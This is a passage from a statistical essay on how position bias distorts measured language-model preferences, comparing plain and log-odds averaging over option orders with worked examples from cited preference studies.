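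| x first | x second | Order-balanced probability | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A fair coin in both orders |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Usually picks the first option |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Always picks the first option |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Always picks the second option |

Whoever writes the list decides the always-first model's answer by choosing which option goes first. The average over orders is correct for all four models, but only the separate probabilities for each order show how the models differ.

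Studies that run both orders already have these numbers and should report them. Ten calls per order are enough to tell the extremes apart. There is only about a one in a million chance that a fair coin would pick x in all ten calls in the first order and in none of the ten in the second.

Other averages are ambiguous in the same way. The average of 0.65 in the running example could also come from a model with no ordering effect, or from one that picks x every time when x comes first and 30% of the time when x comes second.

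### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) defend averaging in detail in *Utility Engineering*. To test whether a model's choices fit a consistent set of values, they wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and showed them to models in pairs as options A and B. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and the model had to answer with one letter. In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0, then swapped the outcomes and pooled the answers from both orders. With ten calls in each order, the standard error of a pooled share is at most 0.11.

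They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies from one choice to the next. Each outcome's utility follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance σ², and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>)/√(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

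where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The fit looks for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed shares across all pairs. If x and y both have variance 1, an order-balanced probability of 0.65 corresponds to a gap of about 0.54 between their means.

A share of 0.5 corresponds to equal means. The fit uses only pooled shares, so it gives the same result for the fair coin and the always-first model. More generally, position bias moves the pooled share toward 0.5, and the fit can match that shift either by moving the two means closer together or by increasing the variances.

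The fitted utilities predicted choices well, especially for larger models. The result also holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, on four kinds of outcomes. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of choices on pairs left out of the fit, and never less than 88.9%.

### The argument that "always A" means indifference

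In Appendix G, Mazeika and colleagues discuss pairs for which a model picks the same letter in both orders. When GPT-4o had no confident preference, it often leaned toward A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly toward B. They suggest that models express indifference this way when the prompt doesn't allow a "no preference" answer. If so, averaging over both orders turns "always A" into 0.5, which is the right value for an indifferent model.

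Their example is a choice between money and a car. GPT-4o picked the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000 and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. At $3,000, it picked whichever option was labeled A. So its choice depends on the amount, and the letter determines it only somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000.

Mazeika and colleagues compared utility models fitted with and without averaging over the two orders. They found that averaging gave markedly better predictions of held-out choices across many language models, and they call this strong evidence that order effects are a learned way to indicate neutrality.

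Buchanan and Foster's identical portfolios support part of this, since models do sometimes settle on a fixed letter when the options are identical. But settling on a fixed letter doesn't prove that a model has no preference among the options.

### Another explanation for the better fit

Averaging would also improve the fit if the model had a preference in every pair and a constant lean toward the first option. Suppose a model prefers x to y and y to z, each by 1 on the log-odds scale, and x to z by 2. Coming first adds 1.5. A researcher shows each pair in only one order:

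| Pair | Listed first | Log-odds of the preferred option | Its probability | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | y | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| y and z | z | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| x and z | x | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

In the single-order data, y usually beats x, z usually beats y, and x usually beats z. No set of utilities can reproduce this cycle. After averaging, x beats y, y beats z, and x beats z, so the fit improves greatly, even though the model isn't indifferent between any two of these options. The better fit shows that averaging removed something unrelated to the outcomes, which is a good reason to average. But it doesn't show whether the ordering effect was the model's way of expressing indifference or a lean toward one position across all comparisons.

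The car example has the same limitation, because a constant lean toward A would also decide the choice near a tie and be outweighed by a large enough difference in money. Testing more amounts would help. If GPT-4o also picked A in both orders at $3,500, it could hardly be exactly indifferent between the car and both amounts, since it presumably prefers $3,500 to $3,000. It might instead have a weak preference that the lean overrides, or no settled ranking of cars against money within that range.

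A sharper test would look at pairs with a clear but not overwhelming favourite. If choosing the same letter in both orders only signals indifference, order should not affect these pairs, but if the model has a constant lean toward one position, it should, as with the 88% favourite in the earlier table of near-ties. Another test would fit utilities to the unaveraged answers with an added term for position. If that fits as well as the averaged model, removing a shared lean is enough to explain the improvement.

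Even an excellent fit after averaging doesn't prove that one ranking underlies the choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested seven open models for patterns that a single ranking with the same noise for every item can't produce. It found significant evidence of such patterns in all seven, even with wording and order fixed. For instance, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

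The Thurstonian model is more flexible than the models this test rules out, because it gives each outcome its own variance. It still can't produce a true cycle, since the outcome with the higher mean must win more than half the time. A few cycles are compatible with predicting 94% of choices, so a single ranking can fail even when accuracy is high.

### Letting the model say it has no preference

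A more direct way to test for indifference is to offer it as an answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) did this for one of the best-known results in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o compared lives from 11 countries on two scales. A four-point scale forced it to favour one side, and its answers produced a hierarchy of countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

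This supports the idea that forced choices can make an indifferent model look opinionated, but it casts doubt on the claim that averaging fixes the problem. The researchers made every comparison in both orders and averaged the ratings, which should have cancelled a fixed bias toward one position, yet the hierarchy remained.

GPT-4o's neutral answers may not show what it prefers either. Developers have good reason to train a model to answer that all lives have equal value, and the model could learn to give that answer while still favouring some countries in forced choices.

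Models often choose neutral answers when they are offered. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and included "equal preference" and "depends" as possible answers. The models chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time. However, "depends" can mean that the question lacks detail, not that the options are equally good.

Indifference does not have to produce a 50–50 split either. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose on behalf of imaginary users. The prompt gave a user's attitude to one thing, such as risk, and said that the user had no preference about a second, such as colour. The models correctly reported this neutrality when asked. But reversing the stated attitude still shifted their choices about the second thing by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of the test scenarios, depending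 on the model. When the prompt instead gave the user a definite preference about the second thing, shifts this large occurred in at most 3.6% of scenarios.

The models made these choices for simulated users, so the results are weak evidence of what the models themselves prefer. But they suggest that when a model has to choose without a real preference, its choice can depend on irrelevant parts of the prompt. Balancing the order removes only one of these influences.

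### Preferences that disappear at temperature 0

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, argue that some order effects override real preferences. They tested three small models that are now old: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. They sort preferences into three classes according to the order-balanced probability of the favoured option at two temperatures:

| Class | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
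|---|---|---|
| Robust | About 1 | Above 0.5 |
| Fragile | About 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Indifferent | About 0.5 | 0.5 |

They illustrate a fragile preference with a model that assigns utility 5 to option a and 5.1 to option b, plus a bonus of 0.2 for whichever comes first. At temperature 0, a wins by 5.2 to 5.1 when it comes first, and b wins by 5.3 to 5 when it comes first. The model always picks the first option, so each option's choice probability, averaged over the two orders, is 0.5.

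At temperature 1, suppose the first option's utility also gets a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4, with all values equally likely. When a comes first, it wins if the amount is above −0.1, which has probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. When b comes first, it wins if the amount is above −0.3, which has probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. With this noise, the order-balanced probability of b is (0.375 + 0.875)/2 = 0.625, which shows the model's existing preference for b.

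Yin and colleagues asked models which of two colours was better for a child's room, using one pair for each model at each of four quality levels. At temperature 0, all twelve pairs were order-dependent, with the model choosing the same position at least 98% of the time. The researchers had selected pairs in which neither colour won consistently, so this result doesn't show how common order dependence is. At temperature 1, with 600 calls per pair, the model had a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the twelve pairs.

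Five of the eight preferences were small, with splits between 54–46 and 56–44, and the largest was 65–35. The published p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, and only seven of the eight would be significant in two-sided tests. But the tests treat all 600 answers as draws from a single probability, which overstates the noise when each order gets half the calls and order matters this much. Three of the results had p-values below one in a million, so at least some hidden preferences are real. The same test found five hidden preferences among twelve pairs of résumés.

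Yin and colleagues conclude that order can make a model choose the option it prefers less, which is correct by their definition. A model that prefers b at temperature 1 but always picks the first option at temperature 0 will choose a whenever a comes first. But many people would call a 55–45 preference a near-tie.

Both accounts find that the model tends to choose a fixed position or letter when the options are close, and both measure the underlying preference by averaging choices over orders. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled at temperature 1, where a fragile preference can show up in the average. But they made only ten calls per order, too few to distinguish a choice probability of 0.55 from 0.5 for a single pair, so much of what Yin and colleagues call fragile would look like indifference in *Utility Engineering*.

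They differ on what the lean means. In Appendix G, each model usually leans the same way across its uncertain choices. In the colour experiment, the lean depended on quality. GPT-4o-mini picked the first colour 98% of the time when both were ideal for the room and 21% of the time when both were harsh. If picking a fixed position signals indifference, that position would have to change with the quality of the options. An ordering tendency that varies with quality seems a more natural explanation, although nobody has established the mechanism. Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same reversal, but Yin and colleagues don't report a test for hidden preferences in that model.

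### Adding preference and position on the log-odds scale

In the logit model introduced with the near-ties, x's log-odds are its content advantage *d* plus or minus the position advantage *a*, and at temperature 0 their sign determines the answer. The preference is robust if *d* is larger than *a* in absolute value, fragile if it is smaller but not zero, and absent if *d* is zero. The running example, with *d* = 0.9 and *a* = 1.3, is fragile.

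For a one-token answer, temperature divides both *d* and *a*, so it never changes which option *d* favours. It does change how clearly the plain average shows that preference. In the running example, raising the temperature from near zero makes the preference clearer at first, but by temperature 2 the added randomness has started to obscure it again.

To recover *d*, a researcher can average the log-odds instead of the probabilities:

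*d* = ½[log(p1/(1 − p1)) + log(p2/(1 − p2))].

Converting *d* back into a probability gives 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>), which is 0.71 in the running example, compared with 0.65 for the plain average. A Thurstonian model with a position term instead averages Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) and converts the result back with Φ, which gives 0.70, so the choice between the two models hardly matters here.

With two options, the plain and log-odds averages always favour the same one. The plain average is above 0.5 exactly when p1 is greater than 1 − p2, and so is the log-odds average. They disagree only about the strength of the preference. The shares that Yin and colleagues published for colours and positions imply roughly these values at temperature 1:

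| Model | Favoured colour | Probability when first | Probability when second | Plain average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Gentle coral | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Pale linen | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | Hot pink | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The log-odds average is further from 0.5 each time because a strong position bias pulls the plain average toward the middle. But the last log-odds average is sensitive to small changes in the measured rates. It would fall from 0.87 to 0.79 if Llama picked hot pink 97% of the time, instead of 99%, when hot pink was listed second.

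The logit model can be tested only by fitting it to many pairs at once, because some *d* and *a* will fit any two probabilities between 0 and 1 from a single pair. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) give each response a score and each judge one position term, so that *d* is the difference between two scores. They show that plain averages generally can't fit such a set of scores. For example, if x scores 2 higher than y, y scores 2 higher than z, and coming first adds 2, the plain averages are 0.74 for the two neighbouring pairs and 0.94 for x against z. Scores that reproduce the 0.74s would predict only 0.89 for x against z.

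One position term per judge is a strong assumption, though. It would fail for GPT-4o-mini's colour choices, where the lean changes direction with quality. Position terms also differ greatly between judges. For models comparing summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated terms of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Negative values mean a lean towards the second summary.

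Position can drive individual choices even when the position term is near zero. Among the 142 pairs on which DeepSeek's verdicts depended on the order, it picked the summary shown first in both orders for 38 pairs and the one shown second in both orders for 68. Averaging the log-odds separately for each pair doesn't assume the same position bias for every pair, but it needs good estimates of the probabilities in both orders.

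### A life or $30

The two averages can differ greatly. The commenter who asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between saving a life and receiving $30 also reversed the order of the options. Based on the token probabilities, the model had a 32% chance of choosing to save the life when that option came first and a 99.999% chance when it came second.

The plain average is (0.32 + 0.99999)/2 = 0.66, which looks like a mild preference for saving the life. The log-odds are −0.75 and 11.51, which average 5.38, or a probability of 0.995. On this scale, a 68% chance of taking the money is weak evidence against a preference for the life, while a 99.999% chance of saving it is very strong evidence for that preference.

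If the figures are right, they are hard to explain as indifference. The content advantage of 5.4 is large, but a position advantage of 6.1 for the second option reversed the choice. This would be a much more serious case of order overriding a preference than a 55–45 split between colours.

However, *Utility Engineering*'s first author couldn't reproduce the 32% with the same prompt: GPT-4o-mini chose the life more than 95% of the time. The commenter's reruns gave the unstable results described earlier, so the original figure may describe only one of the model's states. Replacing 0.32 with 0.95 raises the plain average from 0.66 to 0.97, but the log-odds average only from 0.995 to 0.999.

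The commenter also tried a prompt stating explicitly that the person would die if the model took the money. GPT-4o-mini then chose the life more than 99.9% of the time in both orders. That result is closer to the log-odds average than to 0.66, but the new question was also clearer. With the original prompt, the model may have been comparing two pieces of good news instead of deciding whether someone would live.

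The log-odds average depends heavily on how close the larger probability is to 1. If that probability were 0.999 instead of 0.99999, the log-odds average would fall from 0.995 to 0.96, although the plain average would barely change. The result also depends on the choice of curve. For the original figures, the logit version gives odds of 217 to 1 for the life, whereas the Thurstonian version gives a probability of 0.97, or odds of about 34 to 1.

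### When an option never appears in the sample

The commenter could read probabilities such as 0.99999 directly, but a researcher who counts answers usually can't estimate them. If the model picks x in every call in one order, the observed share is 1 and the log-odds are infinite, which makes the average log-odds over both orders infinite too. Cai and colleagues warn of the same problem when fitting many pairs, where an option that wins all its comparisons can have no finite best-fitting score.

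Even when it is finite, the log-odds estimate is unstable if *p* is close to 0 or 1. With *n* calls in one order, its standard error is roughly 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)). For 100 calls, that is 0.33 when *p* is 0.9 and 1.0 when *p* is 0.99. When *p* is 0.99, 37% of samples would contain no choice of y, which makes the estimate infinite.

A common remedy is to add half a choice to each option's count, which keeps the log-odds finite. But the result then depends on the number of calls. For GPT-4o-mini's reported probabilities, typical samples would give:

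| Calls per order | Plain average | Log-odds average after adding half a choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.66 | 0.995 |

The plain average is close after ten calls. The log-odds average keeps rising with more calls because even 1,000 are too few to distinguish 0.999 from 0.99999. When one option never appears, reporting the two counts and a lower limit on the strength of the preference is safer than reporting a single log-odds average.

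### Choosing an average

The plain average describes the model's behaviour, specifically how often it will pick x if each order is equally common. For GPT-4o-mini's reported figures, the average is 66%, so we should not expect 99.5% of users to see it choose the life.

The log-odds average estimates how strongly the content favours x after removing an additive position bias. It is better for comparing preference strength across pairs or fitting scores to many options, provided the probabilities are well measured. It predicts how often the model would choose x without position bias only if the effects of content and position add on the log-odds scale.

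With more than two options, averaging the probabilities and averaging their logarithms can produce different favourites. Suppose x, y and z have content weights of 0.95, 1 and 0.1, and the first, second and third positions multiply an option's weight by 10, 3 and 1. Each option's probability is its share of the total weight. Over the rotations xyz, zxy and yzx, the probabilities average 0.475 for x and 0.444 for y, so x ranks first. Averaging the logarithms ranks y first, which matches the content weights.

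Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, prove that if the additive model is right, averaging log-probabilities over all rotations recovers the content weights exactly. The position terms then have the same total for every option and disappear when the probabilities are rescaled, so reversing the list should no longer affect the answer. In the tests described earlier, reversing the list still changed some of AnyJev's answers, so the additive model is only an approximation.

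Removing position bias also doesn't make the remaining preference independent of the other options. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the original two. After they corrected for position, the log-odds between the original two still shifted in all twelve models. For Gemma 4 31B, the average score on this test corresponds to a shift of about 2.7, three times the content advantage in the running example.
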